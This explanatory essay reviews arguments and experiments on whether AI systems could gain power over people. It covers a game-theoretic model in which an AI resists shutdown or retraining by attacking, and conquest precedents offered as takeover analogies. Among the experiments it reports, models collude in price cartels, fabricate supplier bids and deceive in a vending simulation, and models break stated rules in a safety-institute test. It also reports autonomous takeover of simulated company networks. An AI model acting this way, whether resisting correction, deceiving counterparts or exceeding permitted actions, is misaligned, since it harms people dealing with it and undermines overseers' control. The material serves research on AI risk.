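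An AI system can also be the declining side. If it expects its developer to replace it with a better system next month, its best chance of resisting may be now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the model to governments and concludes that one might attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence, starting a war between humans.

According to *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 largely because they didn't believe any deal with Hitler would be enforceable. But the paper also notes that long wars often end in negotiated settlements, which would be hard to explain if distrust always ruled out a deal.

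### Contracts for machines

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to use the law to make promises between people and AI credible. At present an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to delete or retrain a system that shares 40% of its goals if it can have one that shares 80%. A system able to foresee this has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with illustrative payoffs, in which an attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it:

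| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein don't think a simple right not to be shut down would reliably solve it either. Such a right benefits the AI at people's expense, so the AI would expect people to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

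"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. An AI could then sell a new vaccine for computing time and keep what it earned. A court can enforce a contract of that size. In the paper's model, each sale gives each side a payoff of 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, but the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 sales, each has earned more than an attack would have brought. This works only if neither side knows in advance which sale will be the last, because a side that knew would have a reason to attack at that point.

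Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, neither side in these cases could copy itself or build replacements for the other's workers.

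The arithmetic also leaves out the chance that trading stops. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally mean that more sales were needed, but that holds only if the discount is small. If each sale has a fixed chance of being the last, the expected total gain is 3 divided by that chance, however long the two sides are willing to continue. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%, which with one sale a day is roughly a 20% chance of a breakdown each year. The payoffs are illustrative, and if sales were more valuable, trade could remain worthwhile at a higher risk. But a system that expected to lose its rights within months might still expect to gain more by seizure than by trade.

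Even if both sides would gain more from trade than from war, they may still fight. Each side should trade if it expects the other to trade, but should attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak and people could make them work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would be evidence of good faith.

The most obvious objection is that an AI could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or more computing power. To guard against this, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and they would punish offences more severely the more they helped a system escape control. People should also keep some way to harm AI systems in a war, such as an off switch that works only some of the time, or a way to cripple the production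 of advanced chips.

They argue that the rights would still reduce the danger on balance, because in their model conflict is practically certain without them. This depends heavily on the payoffs they chose, and they acknowledge that other models of the starting position are possible. The rights would add to the resources of a system that would have left people alone anyway, without preventing a war. If the system would have attacked, they might only postpone the attack until it was strong enough to win easily.

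Salib and Goldstein concede that rights make no difference if a system can already defeat people with almost no loss to itself: "We are dead either way." They propose rights for systems in a wide middle range, strong enough to threaten people but with something to lose from a fight and something to gain from trade. Even there, a lasting peace would not guarantee people much influence. AI systems that worked day and night and reinvested their earnings could come to own most of the economy through lawful contracts, a form of gradual disempowerment.

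## Whether intelligence has brought power among people and societies

Zador and LeCun remark that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest. Psychologists and economists have gathered relevant evidence by studying the intelligence-test scores of managers, politicians and high earners. These studies show who ends up in charge, not who wants to be, so they test whether intelligence helps people gain power more than whether it makes them seek it.

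### Test scores at the top

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, pooled 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership. The square of that correlation is about 0.07, so intelligence accounts for about 7% of the variation in leadership. If both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the better leader about 59% of the time. The correlation was 0.21 before it was corrected for the fact that people in such samples differ less in intelligence than people in general. Leadership also correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their test scores, so part of the link may come from people assuming that their leaders are clever.

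Sweden has unusually good data, because its army used to test nearly every man at 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the scores of 1.3 million men to their later careers. About 26,000 of them became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men, but fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5%. Army psychologists had also rated each man on qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, and these ratings were better than the cognitive scores at predicting who would become a chief executive. Adams and colleagues then combined both measures with height. For every chief executive of a large company, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination than the median large-company chief executive but didn't get such a job during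 the seven years studied.

Politicians in Sweden are also cleverer, on average, than the people they represent. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) examined every municipal politician and national legislator in the country and found that this held after accounting for family background. The link between intelligence and earnings, though, weakens near the top. Among about 59,000 Swedish men studied in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Marc Keuschnigg and two colleagues, 2023), average test scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

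Zador and LeCun are therefore right that the people in charge are seldom the smartest. But a weak correlation would produce this pattern even if extra intelligence always helped. Very few people are brilliant, so most people with the stamina, connections and luck to reach the top are not brilliant either. Suppose that leadership has a correlation of 0.27 with intelligence at every level, and take the best leader out of every thousand people. On average, these leaders would score about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, or roughly 14 IQ points, which is higher than about 82% of people. Sweden's large-company chief executives have almost exactly the same average.

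### Too clever to follow

Some psychologists think that beyond a certain point, more intelligence makes a leader seem less effective. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 379 mid-level managers, mostly from multinational companies, and had intelligence scores for 171 of them. About eight subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated each manager. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell.

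The study tested a theory that Simonton published in 1985. According to the theory, a leader who is far cleverer than the group may propose solutions the others can't understand, use language they find difficult, and seem aloof. A leader who is only slightly cleverer may be challenged by cleverer rivals. The theory predicts that these disadvantages balance when the leader is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, so a cleverer group can have a cleverer leader.

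The evidence for the decline is thin. If the scores followed the bell curve the paper describes, only about a dozen of the 171 managers had an IQ above 128, where the fall in ratings is clearest. The ratings also measure how leaders seem to the people around them, not what they achieve. Antonakis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between the estimated intelligence of American presidents and historians' ratings of their performance, even though the brightest presidents tended to win their elections by the narrowest margins. They also expect the best IQ to be much higher for chief executives than for middle managers.

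The theory assumes that leaders don't simplify their language for their listeners. A language model can explain the same plan in different words to a physicist and a ten-year-old, so it might avoid much of this penalty. A system that gained power by controlling a payment network also wouldn't need anyone to think of it as a good leader.

### How far the human range can be stretched

Intelligence accounts for more of the variation in leadership when the people in a sample differ more in intelligence. Among professional basketball players, height barely predicts who scores most, but a team of six-year-olds would hardly score at all against them. Suppose each extra point of intelligence kept adding the same amount to leadership, but intelligence varied ten times as widely as it does among people. Intelligence would then account for about 89% of the variation in leadership instead of 7%. Nobody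 knows whether the effect of each point would stay the same, and the study of middle managers suggests it might not. But the calculation shows that we can't predict the effect of a much larger gap in intelligence from a weak correlation among people.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that the human range of intelligence is so narrow. Grace notes that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while estimates of the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random run from 400 to 2,800. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but world-champion level only in 1997. If people differ this much, the small rewards for greater intelligence are evidence that it brings little power. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people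 of average intelligence, and points out that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

This is a good reason to doubt that a system slightly cleverer than the cleverest person would soon be in charge, but it is weaker evidence about systems well beyond that level. Chess programs kept improving after one beat the world champion in 1997, and today the champion would lose a match to a program running on a phone. The only observed gap in general intelligence much larger than those among people is between people and other animals, and some researchers think individual intelligence explains surprisingly little of human dominance over other animals.

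### Inherited knowledge

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human power mostly to collective learning, in which each generation starts with what earlier ones worked out. In experiments he describes, toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and cause and effect, but were far better at copying a solution that someone had shown them. He also tells the story of Burke and Wills, explorers who starved in 1861 in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for many thousands of years. The explorers were intelligent and had a strong motive to find safe food, but they ate nardoo, a fern that local people used for flour, without preparing it in the way that makes it safe.

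If Henrich is right, a larger population should have better technology, even if its members are no cleverer. With more people, there are more chances that someone will improve a technique, and less risk that a skill will die with the last person who has it. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) by counting the fishing tools that ten Pacific island societies used around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations also had more complicated tools. Ten societies is a small sample, though, and the pattern may not hold everywhere. The anthropologist Mark Collard and his colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers, climate explained the variety of tools better than population did.

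Grace uses the same idea against the argument that AI will overpower people because it is more intelligent. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from the other side of the world. Bob's advantage comes almost entirely from the work of many other intelligent people. Grace therefore expects a machine as intelligent as one human to achieve almost nothing without a society to draw on. Even a machine twice as clever as anyone alive would not get technology twice as good as ours. It would add a little more to society's stock of technology and could buy a larger share of it.

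Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, joined the project, but it still took that much work. If a new weapon takes the work of a hundred thousand people, an entity somewhat cleverer than one person should not be able to invent a better one alone.

### People with tools against machines with tools

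In discussing superintelligence, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly credit knowledge and technology, not better brains, with modern people's power to change the planet's climate (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that AI is itself one of the tools that make people more capable. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI and people who also have AI.

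Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system. An inventor can design a better way to manage air traffic, but airports still rely on technology from the middle of the last century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Organisations have to change their habits, governments have to change rules, and people have to agree to give a system access. A system can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to lead to the kind of superintelligence that worries people.

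Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They also expect that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim was not about biology. They think forecasting leaves little room for improvement once a trained team has made good use of the available data, whereas a chess program can gain a great deal by calculating more moves.

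People with tools may not keep up, however. A commenter on Grace's essay argues that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will beat one AI system working with a person. In chess, for example, a strong player working with a program could for some years beat the program alone, but today the player adds little or nothing. Grace expects people with tools to do better at large, slow tasks. The time it takes to fetch a calculator hardly matters to someone buying a house, but it would matter to someone who had to fetch one before each of a thousand decisions a day. If so, people could remain competitive in planning a research programme for longer than in trading shares or defending a computer network.

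### Markets and offices as information processors

Large societies also need ways to combine what millions of strangers know. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that markets, bureaucracies and democracies do this by simplifying. A baker can learn from the price of flour that it is scarce without knowing why, and a census sorts millions of people into a few categories. These simplifications let people who each understand very little act together on a huge scale. The economic historian Brad DeLong calls the result an "anthology intelligence".

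The person who benefits from such a system need not be the cleverest in it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators, which were large storehouses, bought grain from farmers and then mixed in just enough good grain to raise poor grain to a higher-priced grade. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how a technical-looking system was harming them. The owners profited because they controlled the elevators, where the grain was mixed.

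Farrell and Shalizi see language models as another technology of this kind, one that condenses a vast amount of human writing into a form people can use. They doubt that even much better AI could replace bureaucracy, because officials often have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. An American public-works agency in the Depression, for example, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and calculation could not have settled which mattered more. Statistical models also tend to do well on common cases but badly on unusual ones. An official who meets an unusual case can reconsider what the rule is for, whereas an algorithm may apply the rule anyway, with high confidence.

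These are good reasons to think that AI would govern imperfectly, but a ruler can govern badly and stay in power. Farrell and Shalizi themselves mention Maoist China, where provincial officials exaggerated the harvests and the central authorities then took so much grain that more than 30 million people starved. The government stayed in power despite its disastrously false picture of the country.

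Grace points out that much of the argument for AI takeover already applies to companies. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power, and can do things far beyond any individual, but people mostly keep the harm within limits. One could reply that companies consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign. Grace accepts that this might be the relevant difference, but then the argument for takeover has to depend on it and not on superior ability alone. A company staffed mostly by AI agents would have far fewer people who could refuse an order.

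### A population of copies

The argument from culture can also count against the critics. If human power comes from large numbers of minds that share what they know, AI systems may be better suited to this than people. A surgeon trains for more than ten years and can pass on her skill only by helping to train someone else for as long, whereas a developer can start thousands of copies of a trained system in a day. When one copy solves a problem, it can record the solution for all the others. Copies can also use the same search engines, laboratories and software as people. Grace largely accepts this reply. She guesses that AI systems will easily surpass people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, which would make their position stronger than their individual intelligence suggests.

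On this view, the Manhattan Project is less reassuring. One system cleverer than von Neumann could not have replaced a hundred thousand people, but a hundred thousand copies might have done all the thinking. They could not have done most of the physical work, because much of the workforce was building and running the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Grace argues more generally that the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total, and how much of it serves their own ends. All AI together probably couldn't take over the world if it were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but it probably could if it equalled a million human civilisations.

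Henrich attributes progress partly to people trying different things, but a thousand copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake. Some knowledge is also hard to find in writing. People pick up customs by living among others, and a factory's design contains ideas that even its owner may not be able to explain. Grace thinks AI systems could probably learn from these sources too, but only if people gave them the same opportunities humans have.

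Grace considers access a serious obstacle in general. What a person can do today depends on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and on roles such as citizen or president. AI systems don't vote or own property, and the money they earn goes to their owners. Those owners may also hesitate to rely on systems whose values they can't check, even if the systems do the work well. Under these conditions, Grace expects AI to add to shared knowledge and wealth, much as a brilliant employee does. She allows that it might take power in the long run as it becomes more capable. Her argument gives an economic basis to LeCun's image of AI as staff. But people can remove this obstacle, and an owner who wants more work from an AI agent has a reason to give it more accounts, money and authority.

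Grace also says she knows of no reason to expect a more intelligent party to gain ground on one that starts with more money, allies and legal rights. But in history, parties that started with far less have sometimes ended up in control.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that AI systems might be able to take control with only a fairly modest advantage. In the early sixteenth century, small groups of Europeans, sometimes only a few hundred men, seized large states or the trade routes of whole regions from peoples who vastly outnumbered them. They had better ships, steel weapons, horses in the Americas, and some experience of earlier conquests, which was far less than the technology people usually imagine a superintelligence having.

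| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | About 500 men in 1519 | 168 men in 1532 | Warships and roughly 1,000 men at Malacca in 1511 |
| Disease | Smallpox struck the capital during the war | An epidemic may have killed the emperor before the invasion | No comparable help |
| Local allies | Tens of thousands of soldiers, many from Tlaxcala | Several peoples under Inca rule | Some local rulers and captains |
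| How long control lasted | Until 1821 | Until 1824 | Hormuz until 1622, Malacca until 1641, Goa until 1961 |

The invaders were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the conquests don't show that intelligence leads to dominance. They do show that a party can overpower its opponents without being much cleverer, since differences in equipment, experience and organisation were enough. This fits Henrich's view of where human power comes from. The low correlation between intelligence and leadership is therefore little protection against domination by AI, because an AI system could have other advantages like these.

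Disease makes two of the three cases harder to apply to AI. The Mexica, who ruled the Aztec Empire, drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed the new emperor and much of the population before Cortés returned to besiege it. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between two sons of the old emperor, whose death had led to the war. Disease gave Albuquerque no such help, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. He is Kokotajlo's best evidence that a small force can succeed without an epidemic, but he captured ports and controlled shipping, and never conquered a large inland state. Three cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that without disease, a modest advantage may be enough to control a trade route but not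 to conquer an empire.

Local allies did much of the fighting. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, alongside tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Mexica rule. Many of these allies probably saw the war as a chance to defeat an old enemy with foreign help. After the war, the Spaniards ruled the allies as well. An AI system with little power of its own might similarly have a great deal of help from people using it against their rivals.

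Kokotajlo's examples are also all successes. In 1520, Pánfilo de Narváez led a larger Spanish force to Mexico to arrest Cortés and lost to him. Eight years later he led about 300 men into Florida, hoping for a conquest like Cortés's. Only four reached Mexico. Narváez had the same kind of weapons as Cortés and came from the same society, but he found no ally like Tlaxcala and no rich empire he could take over by seizing its ruler. An estimate of how often a small advantage leads to conquest would have to include the many expeditions that failed as his did.

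In several cases, the first seizure didn't last. Cortés held the emperor Moctezuma captive for months and tried to rule through him, but lost the city when its people rose against him. Albuquerque took Goa in early 1510, had to abandon it within months, and recaptured it in November. In Peru, the Inca ruler Manco, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, rebelled in 1536 and besieged them in Cuzco for most of a year. His successors held out in the mountains until 1572. Control lasted because ships, soldiers and settlers kept arriving from Europe. A few hundred men could seize an emperor, but they needed the support of a kingdom of several million people to keep what they had taken. An AI system that seized something valuable would likewise need a continuing supply of electricity, chips and repairs that its opponents couldn't cut off.

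## What experiments show about AI influence over people, money and systems

Just as Cortés needed allies, supplies and a capital city he could hold, an AI system trying to gain power today would need people to act for it, money to spend and computers to run on. Researchers have tested how well AI can obtain each of these. In most of the tests they told the system what to aim for, so the results are better evidence of what a capable system can obtain than of what it would try to obtain if left alone.

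### Arguing with champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments comparing how well AI models and people persuade others, run by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models) and other institutions. Almost 7,000 people were the audience. In the first three experiments, they rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

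The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen online workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The shifts in the table are changes in agreement relative to the comparison group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
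|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a score for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, and none scored above the AI average.

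The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people were persuaded, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

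The AI beat champions, but at human speed it was only as good as a well-coached debater, which makes the result hard to interpret as evidence about intelligence. Producing dozens of relevant claims on demand does take wide knowledge, but the AI's advantage might be much smaller in a courtroom or a parliament, where both sides get the same time to speak.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to give money. Each of 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some had first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, some to an AI model, and some to an AI model that didn't mention the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

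### How long a changed mind stays changed

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the audience again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. The people in the charity experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

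More of the effect remains over shorter periods. In an earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked about politics with the model GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Two experiments on other subjects found no fading after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) was a study of 400 people. Compared with a control group, those who had a reflective conversation with AI became more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the gain was just as large 14 days later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot with a moral agenda shifted people's judgements more than a neutral one did, and a difference remained after two weeks. But only about 50 people took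 part, and the later difference was barely statistically significant.

The evidence on resistance to AI persuasion is mixed. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 American adults considered a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner, and then read an AI response. Participants became more confident in their choice when the AI agreed with them. Disagreement didn't make them significantly less confident, but it did make them more likely to see the chatbot as machine-like.

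In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) found nearly the opposite. His team told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

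The two results can both be right. The Michigan participants had already made a personal choice and got one response, while Tomaino's participants had a conversation about a topic such as the best time of day to exercise. People may find it easier to dismiss an AI's judgment on how they should treat a partner than to keep arguing with it about something they don't care much about.

Researchers have also tested chatbots on conspiracy theorists, who might be expected to be especially hard to persuade. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports on 1,514 American adults who believed conspiracy theories about either the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Some talked to a chatbot built to challenge their theory, some read a fact sheet, and some had an unrelated chat about cats and dogs. The researchers concluded that a chatbot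 can counter such theories even while they are new and few facts are available. Knowing more about a subject may slightly reduce AI's advantage over human persuaders. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, that advantage was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

Changing what people think is also different from changing what they do. Another study led by Hackenburg, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition. The AI in the charity experiment had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so its success doesn't mean that whatever changes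 people's minds will also get them to donate.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

If AI is this persuasive, someone should have noticed its effects outside studies by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of them, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology. He does accept the experimental results, including a study in which AI talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and moved them several times as much as a typical political advertisement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also warns that real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

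An obvious reason is that researchers pay participants to stay in the conversation, while a voter who gets a long text from a stranger can delete it. Even so, the missing evidence is only weak reassurance, because campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters, and an effect of one or two points would be very hard to separate from everything else that happens in an election.

None of these experiments demonstrates durable control. Most of the effect disappeared even though nobody tried to change the participants' minds back. A chatbot that talks to the same person every day might have a more lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week. The experiments also compared AI with strangers, using text, so they don't show how it would compare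 with a friend or a trusted doctor.

### Shopkeepers that customers could talk round

An AI system seeking resources could get them lawfully by running a business. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, but the model had to keep it stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

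It lost money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes, which are small, very heavy blocks of metal, for a fraction of their value. It also had what the article calls an identity crisis. A similar experiment in a newspaper's offices used one agent to run a kiosk and another as its chief executive. Futurism reports that even with the second agent in charge, the business started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

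The second phase of Project Vend went better. The agent got newer models and customer-tracking software, and the project expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weekly losses largely stopped as the phase went on. But The Decoder says that people could still manipulate the agent and that it ran into legal difficulties.

Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a cleverer model. There was also no comparison shop with a human manager, and the customers were colleagues of the people running the experiment, so they may have bargained harder for fun than ordinary shoppers would. Still, their success shows that although language models can out-argue debating champions, people can also persuade the models, and a model that gives in easily to customers won't keep much money when it runs a shop.

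The agent gained more control in one sense, since it went from running one shop to several. But people gave it the extra shops, and Anthropic could have closed any of them in an afternoon. If AI systems come to control much of the economy, they are perhaps more likely to start by being given control like this than by taking it. An owner lets an agent run something small, likes the result or just enjoys having it around, and gives it something bigger.

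### A year of selling snacks

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version with much longer trials. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how each model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, managing stock and prices, paying daily fees and dealing with suppliers that may try to take advantage of it. The score is the average over five runs. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 turned $500 into an average of $11,182, the highest result as of July 2026.

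In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a single contest, Opus 5, the best model on its own, came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed relays a report that Opus 5 colluded with its competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that it fabricated supplier bids.

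An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, made less money than its predecessors. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had all used deception and sought power to win. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than the others. This suggests that how much a model earns depends partly on what it is willing to do, as well as on how capable it is. But the models may differ in many other ways, and comparing a handful of them can't establish that dishonesty raises earnings, even in the simulation.

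It would be even harder to conclude that dishonesty pays in a real market, because a simulated supplier can't sue, and a customer who feels cheated can't hurt the business by warning others after the year ends. Opus 5 ended with more than twenty times the money it started with, but it couldn't use the money outside the game, so being more capable only got it a higher score.

### Taking over a simulated company

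Control of a computer network is easier to measure, because an attacker either has the administrator's powers or doesn't. The AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. According to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

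In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, the AI Security Institute reported. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5's first published score was 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

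These attacks started from inside the network. The simulation had no defenders or defensive software, and a model wasn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The results therefore don't show how well the models would do if they had to break into a defended network.

The AI Security Institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help.

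| Model | Network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 32-step attack | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 32-step attack | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32-step attack | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

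The test still had some of its old weaknesses. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders. The network was small, had no real users and, unusually, kept everything on its own premises. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave them better starting access than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or escape a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

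In these tests, unlike in the vending game, greater capability did bring more control over the target network. GPT-5.6 Sol did not get near the goal often enough to count, while its successors reached it every time. The 32 steps cover breaking into the network but not keeping control of it afterwards. There were no defenders to lock the intruder out, restore the machines from backups or unplug them.

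AI's ability to break into networks may be harder to take away than its control of any one network. The Institute found that the best downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking skill. Once a developer has published such a model, it can't recall the copies. The capability will therefore last, but mostly under the control of the people who run the copies.

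### When the task and the rules conflict

All these systems did what someone had asked, at least broadly. The fear of machine rule is more about what a system does when its goal conflicts with its operators' wishes. Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about curing cancer was only hypothetical. A more informative test is to give a model a task, forbid some ways of completing it, and see what it does.

The AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each had to find hidden pieces of text in simulated computer systems while following clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five sometimes used shortcuts or did things the rules prohibited. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos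 Preview.

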